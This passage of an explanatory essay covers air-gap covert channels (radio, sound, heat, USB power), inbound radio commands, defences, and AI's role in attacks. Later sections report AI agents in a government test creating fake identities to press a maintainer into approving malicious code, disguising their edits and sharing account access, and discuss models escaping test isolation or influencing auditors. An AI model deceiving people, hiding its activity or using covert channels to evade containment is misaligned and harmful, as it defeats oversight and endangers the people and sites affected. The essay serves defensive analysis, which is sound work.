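C is the capacity in bits per second. B is the bandwidth in hertz, the width of the band of frequencies the signal occupies. S is the power of the signal at the receiver, and N is the power of the noise in the same band. The logarithm to base 2, log₂, is the number of doublings it takes to get from 1 to the number in brackets. If the signal is as strong as the noise, S/N is 1, the number in brackets is 2, and the channel can carry one bit per second for each hertz of bandwidth. The formula assumes random noise spread evenly over the band.

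Engineers usually give S/N in decibels, where every 10 decibels means a factor of ten. In the RAMBO tests, S/N averaged 30 decibels at one metre, so the signal was 1,000 times as strong as the noise. At seven metres it averaged 8 decibels, or about six times as strong. For an illustrative bandwidth of 1,000 hertz, the formula gives a limit of about 10,000 bits a second at one metre and 2,900 at seven. Real channels stay well below the limit. Guri's fastest error-free rate at seven metres was 100 bits a second.

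Moving the receiver from one metre to seven made the signal about 160 times weaker relative to the noise but reduced the capacity by only about 70 per cent. Even a signal with a hundredth of the noise's power would leave a capacity of about 14 bits a second over the same bandwidth. Distance therefore slows a leak but in theory never stops it, and a patient attacker may accept a very slow channel. In practice, however, the receiver has to find the signal first, and simple on-off signalling fails long before the theoretical limit.

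### The experiments compared

A computer without speakers can still leak data through sound. Guri (2024), in *PIXHELL Attack*, used the faint whine of flat screens. Parts of a screen's power circuits vibrate as the current through them changes, so displaying black and white stripes of a certain width produces a tone. Guri (2025), in *SmartAttack*, used ordinary computer speakers to send sound too high for most people to hear and decoded it on a smartwatch.

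BitWhisper, which Guri and three colleagues presented in 2015, uses heat. One computer's processor warms up and cools down, and temperature sensors in the computer next to it detect the change. The newest of these channels comes from South Korea. In *SPECTER*, Choi, Jung and Yoon (2026) used software to switch USB devices on and off, so that a phone plugged into the computer started and stopped charging, or the light on a mouse went on and off.

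| Experiment | Rate | Distance | Receiver | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio: RAMBO | 1,000 bits a second | 3 m | Software-defined radio with an antenna | Three desktop computers, 2 to 4 per cent of bits wrong |
| Radio: RAMBO, slow setting | 100 bits a second | 7 m | The same | No errors |
| Radio: COVID-bit | 1,000 bits a second | No figure for this rate | Phone or laptop with a small loop antenna | Three desktop computers, 0.8 to 1.8 per cent of bits wrong |
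| Sound: PIXHELL | 5 to 20 bits a second | About 2 m | Phone or laptop | Four screens, with large differences between models |
| Sound: SmartAttack | 5 to 50 bits a second | 6 m or more | Smartwatch | Separate speakers and a laptop, erratic errors |
| Heat: BitWhisper | 1 to 8 bits an hour | 0.4 m | Temperature sensor in another computer | Two neighbouring computers |
| Light: SPECTER, mouse | 1 bit a second | No figure | Person or camera with a view of the mouse | Worked on a Windows laptop, failed on an Ubuntu desktop |
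| USB power: SPECTER, phone | 0.2 to 0.25 bits a second | Length of the charging cable | Phone plugged into the computer | Two phones on two computers |

The RAMBO tests used a software-defined radio, a laboratory receiver that does most of its tuning and decoding in software, and a visitor could not easily explain carrying one. COVID-bit needs only a phone and an antenna that costs about a dollar, plugs into the headphone socket and could pass for a pair of headphones. This makes it the more worrying of the two radio channels, but its range is less clear. In his summary, Guri reports a speed of 1,000 bits a second and a distance of two metres or more, but not the distance at which he tested the speed. One desktop computer had a weak signal even at 60 centimetres, while another had a usable one at two metres.

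The figures for BitWhisper come from two later papers. Choi and colleagues list its rate. *Talking to the Airgap* (Staat, Davidovich and Paar, 2025) gives the distance and a rate of 0.002 bits a second, or about seven bits an hour, which agrees with Choi and colleagues' figure.

Anyone looking at the screen can see PIXHELL's stripes. The malware could wait until night, or show the stripes in shades so close to black that the screen appears to be off. But dimmer stripes make less noise. In Guri's tests on three screens, the signal fell from 33–37 decibels at full brightness to 4–6 decibels at the lowest.

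The SmartAttack results are the hardest to interpret. When a laptop sent 50 bits a second, the watch received everything correctly at seven metres, nothing correctly at eight and everything again at nine. Guri suggests that reflected sound may have helped at the longest distance. Nearly all the error rates are multiples of 1/24, which suggests that each test message had only 24 bits. Even if one bit in ten were usually wrong, about one message in 12 of that length would arrive without errors by luck. The results show that a watch can pick up such a signal across a room, but they are weak evidence of how reliably it can do so.

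Guri wrote or co-wrote the papers on every outbound experiment in the table except SPECTER, so the rates and distances depend heavily on one laboratory's equipment and choices. But the principle has broader support. Staat and colleagues trace this research to a 1998 paper in which Markus Kuhn and Ross Anderson used software to control the radio waves from a computer display.

### The setups that failed in the SPECTER tests

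Choi and colleagues list their failures as well as their successes, whereas most papers on covert channels concentrate on successes. Including the failures gives a better idea of how an attacker would fare with unfamiliar equipment.

Researchers attached five kinds of USB device, one at a time, to a desktop running Ubuntu and a laptop running Windows. None of them gave a usable signal on the desktop. On the laptop, the mouse, webcam and USB hub worked, but the keyboard and wireless headset adapter did not. The headset kept playing after the malware disabled its adapter. The webcam's light was on only while somebody was using the camera, so the malware would have had to wait for a video call or start the camera itself. The hub's light never changed, so an observer had to watch whether the devices plugged into it stopped working.

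Phones worked on both computers, although the Android phone needed a non-default USB setting on the Ubuntu machine. An app on the Android phone decoded the data, but for the iPhone the researchers watched the charging symbol and wrote down the bits by hand. Some combinations made the phone's screen light up repeatedly, which the owner might notice.

The researchers also picked up a radio signal from the USB switching, but only with the antenna touching the cable. They decoded one six-bit message and one 48-bit message without errors, but did not test the signal at a distance or measure error rates. Unlike COVID-bit, SPECTER also requires administrator rights on the isolated computer.

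Letting staff charge phones from isolated computers is already a serious weakness, because a phone can store files and has its own internet connection. SPECTER would matter mainly at sites that allow charging but monitor USB cables for data, since the malware sends nothing over the data wires.

### What 1,000 bits a second can carry

At 1,000 bits a second, sending a 4,096-bit encryption key takes about four seconds. A megabyte, or eight million bits, takes about 2.2 hours, and a terabyte takes about 250 years.

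The slower channels can carry only very short secrets. Sending the same key takes nearly three and a half minutes at PIXHELL's top speed of 20 bits a second, nearly six hours over a charging cable at 0.2 bits a second, and three weeks by heat at eight bits an hour.

These times assume that every bit arrives correctly and carries useful data. At the error rates in RAMBO's fastest test at three metres, a 4,096-bit key would arrive with roughly 80 to 160 wrong bits, and even one wrong bit normally makes a key unusable. The attacker could add error-correcting codes or transmit more slowly. At 100 bits a second, where Guri recorded no errors, the key takes 41 seconds. Each block in the COVID-bit tests had 32 bits of content and 16 bits for timing and error checks, so a third of the transmission was overhead.

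In the RAMBO tests, Guri used 40,000 bits, or five kilobytes, as the size of a short text document, which takes 40 seconds to send. If the estimated 1.5 million documents that Snowden took were all that size, sending them would take nearly two years without a break. Most real documents are much larger, so someone who wants a whole archive still needs a disc or a drive.

Keystrokes suit these channels much better. In the COVID-bit paper, Guri estimates an hour of typing at about 20,000 bits, which takes 20 seconds to send at 1,000 bits a second. Even SmartAttack, at 50 bits a second, could send each key as the user presses it. At five bits a second, the malware would gradually fall behind the typist.

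A password for an isolated network is of little use to somebody who can't reach a keyboard there. A cryptographic key is much more useful if it decrypts data the attacker already has, such as intercepted messages, or if it controls money. The private key for a bitcoin account has 256 bits, which COVID-bit could send in about a quarter of a second at full speed.

### Radio commands to devices without a radio

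Covert channels can also carry commands to malware on an isolated computer. Staat and colleagues found only a few earlier experiments of this kind, all of which used a sensor in the target computer to receive the signal.

| Signal going in | What receives it | Longest distance | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Temperature sensor | 0.4 m | 0.002 |
| Ultrasound | Microphone | 8 m | 166 |
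| Laser | Indicator light | 25 m | 18,200 |
| Infrared light | Security camera | 130 m | 100 |
| Very strong radio waves | Temperature sensor | 20 m | 2.5 |
| Radio waves (Staat and colleagues' method) | The device's own circuit board | 20 m | 1,000 |

The laser is by far the fastest of these, but the attacker needs a clear view of the indicator light. Most isolated computers are in rooms where nobody outside can aim a laser at them, whereas radio passes through many walls.

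Staat and colleagues worked with embedded devices, the small computers built into other equipment. The metal tracks on a circuit board can act as antennas, though they aren't designed to. When a radio wave hits the board, the electronics turn part of it into a small, steady change in voltage. Most chips in such devices contain a converter that measures voltages as numbers. Malware can read these numbers and treat a change as a 1 and no change as a 0, so an outside transmitter can send it data by on-off signalling.

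To find out which of a chip's connections responded to radio waves, and at which frequencies, the researchers recorded each connection with a transmitter off and then on, across a wide range of frequencies. They tested 14 devices. Eight were hardware wallets, which store the keys to cryptocurrency accounts and which some makers advertise as air-gapped. The others included a small drone, development boards for engineers and two boards the researchers had designed themselves. All 14 responded, some only weakly.

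The main communication test used one of the development boards and a 20-watt transmitter to send about 12,000 random bits at 1,000 bits a second. At three metres every bit arrived correctly. At 20 metres 6.2 per cent were wrong, which an error-correcting code could fix. Data also got through a concrete wall with the board five metres away. A much weaker transmitter, of about 50 milliwatts, reached one metre with 7.9 per cent of the bits wrong.

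The researchers also give a top speed of 100,000 bits a second, based on a separate test in which they sent alternating ones and zeros and checked whether the pattern was still visible. They did not receive a message at that speed, and the 20-metre result applies only to 1,000 bits a second.

The researchers made the task easier by taking the devices out of their cases and replacing the locked chips in the wallets with blank ones that could run their own software. An attacker would have to find another way to run software on the wallets. The board only recorded the voltages, and a separate computer decoded them, although the researchers think the device could do the decoding itself. A connection can't do its normal job while it is receiving, so the device might malfunction during that time. All the devices used chips from a single family, and nobody has yet shown that the method works on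 an ordinary desktop computer.

An attacker who knows which device the target uses could buy one and practise on it beforehand. In tests, six boards of the same model responded in largely the same way, and 55 combinations of connection and setting worked on all six. Practising would be much harder if the target used custom-built equipment.

### Why a saboteur cares more about commands

Sabotage, unlike espionage, may not require getting any data out, and its effect may be visible from outside, as when a city loses power. A saboteur behind an air gap lacks control over when the attack happens and what it hits, but a command to set the time and target can be very short. At 1,000 bits a second, an 80-bit command takes less than a tenth of a second to send.

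Stuxnet shows why an attacker would want this control. If its makers had been able to send it a few bits by radio, they could have postponed the attack, adapted it when Iran rearranged the centrifuges, or made the worm delete itself before anyone found it. Staat and colleagues list similar uses, and point out that an attacker often can't get in the same way again. Tampering with a delivery usually works only once, and a site that discovers an infected drive will change its rules.

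An inbound channel could also make malware harder to find, because the program would not need to do anything suspicious until a command arrived, possibly years later.

However, an attacker who can only send doesn't know whether the message has arrived. Repeating the message makes up for random errors, but it doesn't help if somebody has moved or replaced the device. Staat and colleagues believe that combining their receiver with one of the known outbound channels would allow replies, but they have not built such a link. A saboteur can do without commands if the conditions for the attack are predictable enough to write into the program, as Stuxnet also shows.

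### Whether attackers have used these channels

No publicly confirmed malware has used heat, sound or stray radio waves to cross an air gap. ESET found none among its 17 frameworks.

The best-known claim to the contrary is BadBIOS. In October 2013 the security researcher Dragos Ruiu described malware that had infected several of his computers, including the built-in software that runs before the operating system loads. He said that infected machines with no network connection were communicating by ultrasound through their speakers and microphones. Other specialists thought each ability was plausible on its own, but one raised the possibility of a hoax. Ruiu then published data from the computers, and analysts found nothing malicious in it. Nobody has since proven that BadBIOS existed. Later experiments such as SmartAttack make the ultrasound claim more technically plausible, but they are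 not evidence that it happened.

One likely reason for the lack of cases is that the malware first has to get onto the isolated computer. If it gets there on a USB drive, a drive can often bring data back out too, and a half-terabyte drive can hold more than RAMBO could send in a century.

The attacker also needs a receiver close by. In the COVID-bit scenario, an employee or visitor stands within about two metres of the computer with a phone, perhaps on the other side of a wall. An employee willing to do that could often photograph the screen instead. A spy who can hide a receiver in the room might prefer to plant a purpose-built transmitter too, since it would work better than a computer's accidental emissions. Soviet intelligence planted such transmitters in the typewriters found in Project GUNMAN.

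The channels are useful in a narrower set of cases. A site might check everything that leaves on removable media but look less carefully at what comes in. The malware might arrive inside new equipment, so that no drive ever goes back. Or the receiver might be a phone or watch that the attacker has infected over the internet without the owner's knowledge. SmartAttack depends on this last case, in which the attacker has to infect two devices that end up near each other but doesn't have to recruit anyone.

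Supporters of this research can reply that successful use of a covert channel would be very hard to detect. The channel leaves no hidden files on a drive and no entries in a network log. Ordinary programs also write to memory and put a load on the processor, so the activity may look harmless. The receiver can be a phone that leaves the building with its owner. Security companies would also rarely get reports from the isolated computer.

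This is a good argument against concluding that nobody has ever used such a channel. It is a weaker argument that the practice is common, since the researchers who took apart the known air-gap malware would probably have recognised the code for it. The leaked NSA catalogue also listed radio implants for this job, which suggests that one of the best-equipped agencies was willing to pay for hardware. Attackers have probably used these channels rarely, if at all, though a few cases could easily have escaped notice.

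### Shielding, distance and phone bans

Metal shielding is the strongest defence against radio signals. Guri reports that copper foil effectively blocked the signal in the RAMBO tests. Staat and colleagues put their board in a plastic case wrapped in aluminium foil, and could no longer detect any response to the transmitter. With the plastic case alone, they still could. A site can shield a single computer, a cabinet or a whole room, but Guri considers shielding too expensive to use widely.

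Radio shielding does not protect against a phone connected by a charging cable, and the thin metal around a computer does not reliably stop sound. Slowly changing magnetic fields can also pass through some metal enclosures. In an experiment called PowerHammer, which Choi and colleagues list, malware sent data over the mains wiring at 10 or 1,000 bits a second. A shielded room therefore needs filters on every cable that enters it.

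Distance is simpler and works well against weak signals. Keeping phones and other receivers at least ten metres away would have put them out of range in every outbound test in the table with a reported distance. But an attacker with a better antenna, or one who accepts a slower data rate, could pick up signals from further away, and the next paper may make a rule based on a laboratory result out of date. The American military's old 200-foot zone for cipher machines had no firmer scientific basis.

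Distance protects less against signals sent into a computer than against signals coming out, because the attacker chooses the transmitter's power. In open space, the power needed rises with the square of the distance. If 20 watts are enough at 20 metres, 200 metres would take about 2,000 watts. A transmitter that strong would be hard to hide from anyone monitoring the radio spectrum, but it might only have to run for a few seconds.

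A ban on phones and smartwatches is cheap by comparison. It removes the most convenient receivers for COVID-bit, PIXHELL and SmartAttack, and the one that SPECTER needs for its charging signal. The ban works best when nobody on site is knowingly helping the attacker, because someone who does not know their watch is infected has no reason to smuggle it in. An insider can break the rule, and the ban does not remove receivers hidden in the furniture, as Guri acknowledges. The ban is worthwhile even if nobody ever uses a covert channel, because it also makes photographing screens and recording conversations harder.

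Removing speakers would have stopped SmartAttack. Guri designed PIXHELL to get around that measure, but it is slower and has a shorter range, so removing speakers still helps.

Software defences are less promising. A program could watch for suspicious patterns of memory use, but hundreds of legitimate processes use memory constantly, and every such method Guri tried produced many false alarms. Malware with enough privileges could also switch the monitor off. Another option is to mask the signal with pointless calculations. In the COVID-bit tests, running 48 tasks at once reduced the signal from 37 decibels to 1.5. By Shannon's formula, about a tenth of the capacity would remain. The computer would also use much of its processing power to produce noise.

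Sites with shielded equipment may already be partly protected against incoming commands, since a barrier that keeps radio waves in also keeps them out. But Staat and colleagues warn that the usual tests measure only what a device emits. A device with naturally weak emissions could pass them and still respond to a strong transmitter outside. To rule that out, testers would have to aim a transmitter at the device and check whether its voltage readings change.

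## What AI attackers add, from tests and incidents

The attacks described so far needed skilled people at almost every stage to study the target, find the flaws, write the malware and work out whose drive or laptop would cross the gap. By 2026 AI models could do some of this work on their own. Researchers mostly test them as agents, giving a model a goal and some software tools and letting it work through many steps without a person directing each one.

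An AI outside an isolated network may try to get in, either for a human attacker or because getting in would help it complete some other task. Such an AI has to carry out all four of an intruder's tasks. An AI that the owner has installed inside the network may try to reach out. It is already running on a machine there, so it only needs a way to exchange data with the outside world.

Nobody has publicly documented an AI crossing a true air gap in either direction. The evidence comes from tests and incidents on connected networks, which cover only part of what an attacker would have to do to cross an air gap.

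### What gets cheaper and what stays physical

| Task | What an AI makes cheaper | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Getting code in | Finding out which suppliers, contractors and staff have access, and writing to them | A drive, laptop or piece of equipment that goes inside, and someone to bring it |
| Getting it to run | Finding software flaws and making convincing disguised files | Often a copy of the target's equipment to test on, or a person to open the file |
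| Command and control | Writing a payload that needs no orders | A drive, an implant or a nearby transmitter for every new order |
| Exfiltration | Picking out the few files worth stealing | A drive, a nearby receiver or an insider |

Everything in the middle column is work with text and code, which an AI can do from anywhere. Langner thought Stuxnet's makers got into Natanz through contractors. Finding the right contractors is mostly reading, and an AI could compare tender notices, staff profiles and suppliers' customer lists for hundreds of sites in the time an analyst needs for one, but a contractor would still have to carry the malware into the plant.

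AI could do only part of the work of creating a payload that acts alone. For a worm like Stuxnet, it could save the programmers many hours, but the attacker would still need a plan of the plant and a copy of its control equipment. Putting an AI model inside the payload would let it adapt without orders. However, the most capable models run on data-centre hardware that an office computer or industrial controller lacks. A smaller model could fit on a drive, but it would be less capable, and its size would still make the payload easier to notice.

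Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty*, a Czech report of a conference speech, presents an argument that AI weakens isolation. The speaker, cybersecurity entrepreneur Erik Vaughan, argued that firewalls and separate office networks had always relied on scarcity, because an experienced person needed weeks to find the one badly configured machine. He thinks AI has ended that scarcity. His example is a July 2026 attack in Taiwan, in which up to eight AI agents worked almost autonomously and hit a government email system, the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

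A speech is weak evidence for the details of that attack, but the argument is sound for logical isolation, where one badly configured machine can let an intruder through. It applies much less to an air gap, because an attacker can't find a network path that doesn't exist. Vaughan also described attackers who didn't need AI. In late July, they hit more than 30 small water systems in Minnesota whose controllers were connected through mobile modems with default passwords.

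### The 32-step simulated attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

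AISI also set expert-level exercises that each test a single skill, such as finding and exploiting a flaw. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the 32 steps in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished them in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, centred on industrial control systems, and did so in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had got stuck on that simulation's ordinary computers before reaching the industrial part.

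With so few attempts, the difference between three successes and six could easily be due to chance. The longer trend is better established. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, measured by the time a human expert would need. Both new models then beat that trend. Newer models from both companies have appeared since.

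None of these tests included an air gap. AISI gave the models network access, and the simulated attack began after the intruder had got in. The networks had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody has gained access to them.

The models could also see the result of each step and try something else when it failed. A payload behind an air gap usually lacks that feedback, and without command and control it can only try the alternatives its makers built into it. If it had to complete 32 steps in a row, and each worked 95 per cent of the time, it would finish about one time in five.

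The starting point also caused confusion in June 2026, when a claim spread that Mythos had broken into NSA systems. The AI Daily Brief's *The Right Way to Deal With AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that a US senator had misunderstood testimony about a controlled exercise. It also cites an online cybersecurity account, which said that testers in such exercises begin with access to the classified air-gapped networks. The newsletter is a second-hand source, and outsiders can't check the account's claim. If the account is right, the model started inside the isolated network, and the exercise would be evidence of how quickly an AI can help intruders move through such a network, but not of whether it could get into one.

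### Persuading strangers by text

Axios writes that people are already taking jobs that extend AI's reach into the physical world, because bots can do little outside the internet. A hired stranger could post a parcel or leave a drive in a car park but could not walk into a guarded site. To reach inside one, an AI would need to persuade someone with a pass.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The chats lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. They measured each effect against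 the effect of a non-political chat.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

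The AI's lead seems to come mostly from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants were very poor at noticing which persuaders had made things up.

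An AI posing as a supplier's engineer in messages to a contractor would have to give up much of this advantage, because no engineer can type 300 words in a second. It would still persuade about as well as an elite debater, and it could hold hundreds of such conversations at once.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after the chat. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

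The effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect on donations. In the policy experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This would matter little to an attacker who needs somebody to open one file that afternoon, but one who needs a technician to do something at the next maintenance visit would have to keep the conversation going, which takes an AI very little effort.

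The experiments can't show how many employees would carry a drive past a guard, because giving away a bonus pound breaks no rule and puts nobody's job at risk. The participants had volunteered for online studies and were talking to strangers, and the researchers tested only text. The researchers also point out that an AI may be unable to reach its targets, because messaging systems often require users to prove who they are.

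But an AI's most useful helper may be someone who doesn't think they are breaking a rule, such as a technician who needs no persuading to install an update they believe is genuine.

### The agents that pressed a software maintainer

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how AI agents tried to deceive real people during a test in July 2026, although nobody had told them to. AISI had set the agents a hacking exercise on simulated networks and run it 122 times with seven models. It gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

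In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. If each run used only one model, Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code.

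An attack like this could eventually reach an isolated network without the attacker knowing anyone there. Isolated computers also run open-source software, so if a maintainer approves malicious code, an administrator might later carry it across the gap in a legitimate update. But many connected computers would probably receive the update first, and someone might discover the malicious code there before it reached the isolated site.

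AISI stresses that no agent broke out of its test environment, and it found no resulting real-world harm. It can't tell how far the agents treated these people as part of a fictional exercise. It had misconfigured the instructions in some runs, so the agents seemed to have no legitimate way to solve the task. That may have pushed them towards extreme measures, but some agents behaved this way even with correct instructions.

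The behaviour began on 25 July. Three days later, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers and stopped every run within an hour. They caught it with general monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked.

AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". Mitchell (2026), in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*, reports that specialists responded by warning against approval processes that depend on one person's judgement. An isolated site has the same weakness if one technician decides which files go onto the transfer drive.

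### How much repeated attempts help

An attacker who fails once can try again. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and no attempt affects another, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose staff carry media into an isolated network 20 times a week, or 1,040 times a year, and each transfer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing in working malware. These values are assumed, since nobody has measured the chance per transfer at a real site.

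| Chance per transfer (p) | Transfers a year | At least one crossing in a year | At least one crossing in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1,040 | 10% | 65% |
| 0.00001 | 1,040 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 104 | 1% | 10% |

Cutting p to a tenth means the site takes ten years to reach the risk it would otherwise reach in one. Making a tenth as many transfers, or two a week, has the same effect and may be easier to arrange.

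An AI can raise p by finding better flaws or writing better disguises. It has much less influence on n, because the site's staff decide how often anything crosses the gap. An AI can try to break into a public web server thousands of times an hour, but it has to wait for the next drive to cross an air gap. Intelligence services have been willing to wait years to get into a single site, so an AI's patience would not be new.

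AI may matter more by letting an attacker work on many sites at once. If a hundred sites each have an independent 10 per cent risk of being breached in a year, an attacker who would settle for any of them is almost certain to get into at least one that year.

### When attempts are not independent

The formula overstates how much repeated attempts help the attacker if those attempts tend to fail for the same reason. Suppose there is an even chance that the site's scanning station catches this attacker's malware every time. If it doesn't, each transfer has a 0.0002 chance of succeeding. The average chance per transfer is still 0.0001, but the ten-year risk falls from 65 per cent to 44, because in half the cases further attempts achieve nothing.

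Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. In AISI's July runs, one agent posted public messages on a code-hosting site explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used these instructions, so they did not have to start from nothing.

Attempts are least independent when one of them can alert the defenders. The Tesla employee whom Kriuchkov tried to bribe told his employer, and that ended the plan. Suppose that each approach to an employee has a 1 per cent chance of winning a helper and a 10 per cent chance of producing a report that ends the campaign. If there were no reports, 300 approaches would give the attacker a 95 per cent chance of winning at least one helper. With the risk of reports, the chance of winning a helper before the first report is at most about 9 per cent, however many people the attacker approaches.

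In this model, an AI that is twice as persuasive raises the attacker's chance of success from 9 per cent to 17 per cent. If staff report strange requests twice as often, the chance falls from 9 per cent to 5 per cent. Making these requests easy to report may therefore help as much as teaching staff to resist them.

Kriuchkov had to travel to Nevada and was arrested, but an AI attacker that is reported can drop its fake identity and start again with another, as the agent in AISI's test considered doing. A report ends the campaign only if the site's response also stops the next approach, for instance by warning all staff and checking every request through a known telephone number.

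A payload may also cross the gap and then do nothing, perhaps because the plant has changed since the attacker studied it. An AI could prepare a payload for more possible arrangements than a human team would have time for, but it would be guessing from the same incomplete information. If nothing comes back out, the attacker can't tell whether the drive never arrived, the program didn't run or the equipment had changed. The attacker therefore learns little from each failure, unlike the models in AISI's simulated network.

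### Defenders use AI too

Security teams can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. In May, AISI noted that defenders had reported significant advances in finding flaws with recent models. In October, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said that tools built around the company's most capable hacking models had made it far more secure than its staff could have on their own, according to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI has a commercial interest in that claim, but it is plausible because defenders and attackers do the same work to find a flaw.

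Isolated networks get this benefit late because they wait longer for fixes. Meanwhile, attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was. If AI helps them exploit it sooner, while administrators still bring updates in once a month, the isolated computers will be exposed to more known flaws than before. A scanning station for incoming media can benefit sooner because its owner can update it without touching the isolated side.

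### An AI inside the isolated network

Some organisations want AI on their isolated networks. In *Securing Intelligence*, an MIT report, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) argue for air-gapped AI systems because using models on another company's servers raises privacy and security concerns. An air gap addresses these concerns quite well, since the organisation's questions and documents stay inside its network.

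Vaughan would forbid AI on the isolated networks that run power grids, water supplies and other systems on which many lives depend. According to Computertrends, he argues that an air gap protects against an AI outside it but not against one that the owner runs inside. His position conflicts less than it may seem to with allowing AI on networks that hold secret documents, because a model that summarises documents can do much less immediate damage than one connected to a pump.

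An AI behind an air gap could try to send data out through one of the covert channels that researchers have tested. These channels are fast enough to send a password but far too slow for a large model to copy itself out.

People would be an easier route. Staff read what the model writes and may carry its reports and code to other computers, along with any hidden instructions or deliberate flaws in them. The persuasion experiments are also more relevant to an AI inside the air gap than to one outside. The staff know they are talking to an AI, so it can answer at full speed and length, and they may talk to it every day. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI with the wrong aims could influence the people who audit it.

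The site's owner has some advantages too, and can record every word the model writes, check its files before they leave the site, and switch it off. The model can't look up the people it is dealing with or recruit help online. It also knows only what its owner and staff have given it, whereas an AI outside can study its targets for months.

David Mayer, an instructor at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, recommends isolating sensitive AI systems and requiring a person to approve any action that changes something in the physical world, according to IT Brew. Human approval is necessary because an isolated AI that controls machinery could still do harm, for example by giving a bad command to a pump on its own network.

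### OpenAI's offline training and Adler's objection

In 2026, several AI test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic failed to keep models off the internet. Their isolation depended on software or was misconfigured. These failures are weak evidence about the reliability of air gaps, because none of the environments had one.

Some specialists blame the companies more than the models. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, calls the security of the test environments "extremely lax". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne calls one of the failures negligence. They are probably right that the barriers were weak, but more capable models also make old weaknesses more dangerous. AISI said that giving its agents internet access had been an acceptable risk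 with earlier models, and admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider as they improved.

OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models on 20 September and resumed it on 1 October. On 23 October it announced that it would train them without internet access, which it called "the responsible approach", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The models now practise on an "offline world" of stored web pages. OpenAI plans to keep the restriction until better safeguards justify wider access, but hasn't said what those safeguards would be. Infocom, a Greek technology publication, reports that Anthropic had begun to restrict its newest models' internet access two weeks earlier.

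Before resuming, OpenAI had its own agents look for weaknesses in the new arrangement. According to the company's statement, reproduced by ETV Bharat, the agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a weaker result than finding no route at all. The agents also found previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI used to strengthen its defences.

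Offline training is still logical isolation. According to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*, OpenAI's researchers continue to run their experiments remotely, so working connections still lead into the data centres, and only software and settings keep the models from using them.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune why the company might not want to go further. He said that truly separating the data centres from the internet would in practice mean moving the research teams inside them, in Iowa or wherever else the centres are. Infocom reports that he also doubted whether the extra security would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer had said in September that thousands of researchers build, change and test the training environments, which need many different tools and resources.

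Even software isolation has been expensive. In August, OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Adler's objection applies most strongly to a company acting alone, since its rivals could keep working at full speed. It would be much weaker if every leading company had to accept the same restriction. The inconvenience is not unusual, because people who work on classified networks or run nuclear plants already have to go where the equipment is.

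Staff at an air-gapped training centre would also regularly have to bring in new web pages, code changes and software fixes, and take results out for analysis. When training ended, they would take out the model itself, because companies train models to use or sell them. An air gap around training could therefore contain a dangerous model only until the company released it.
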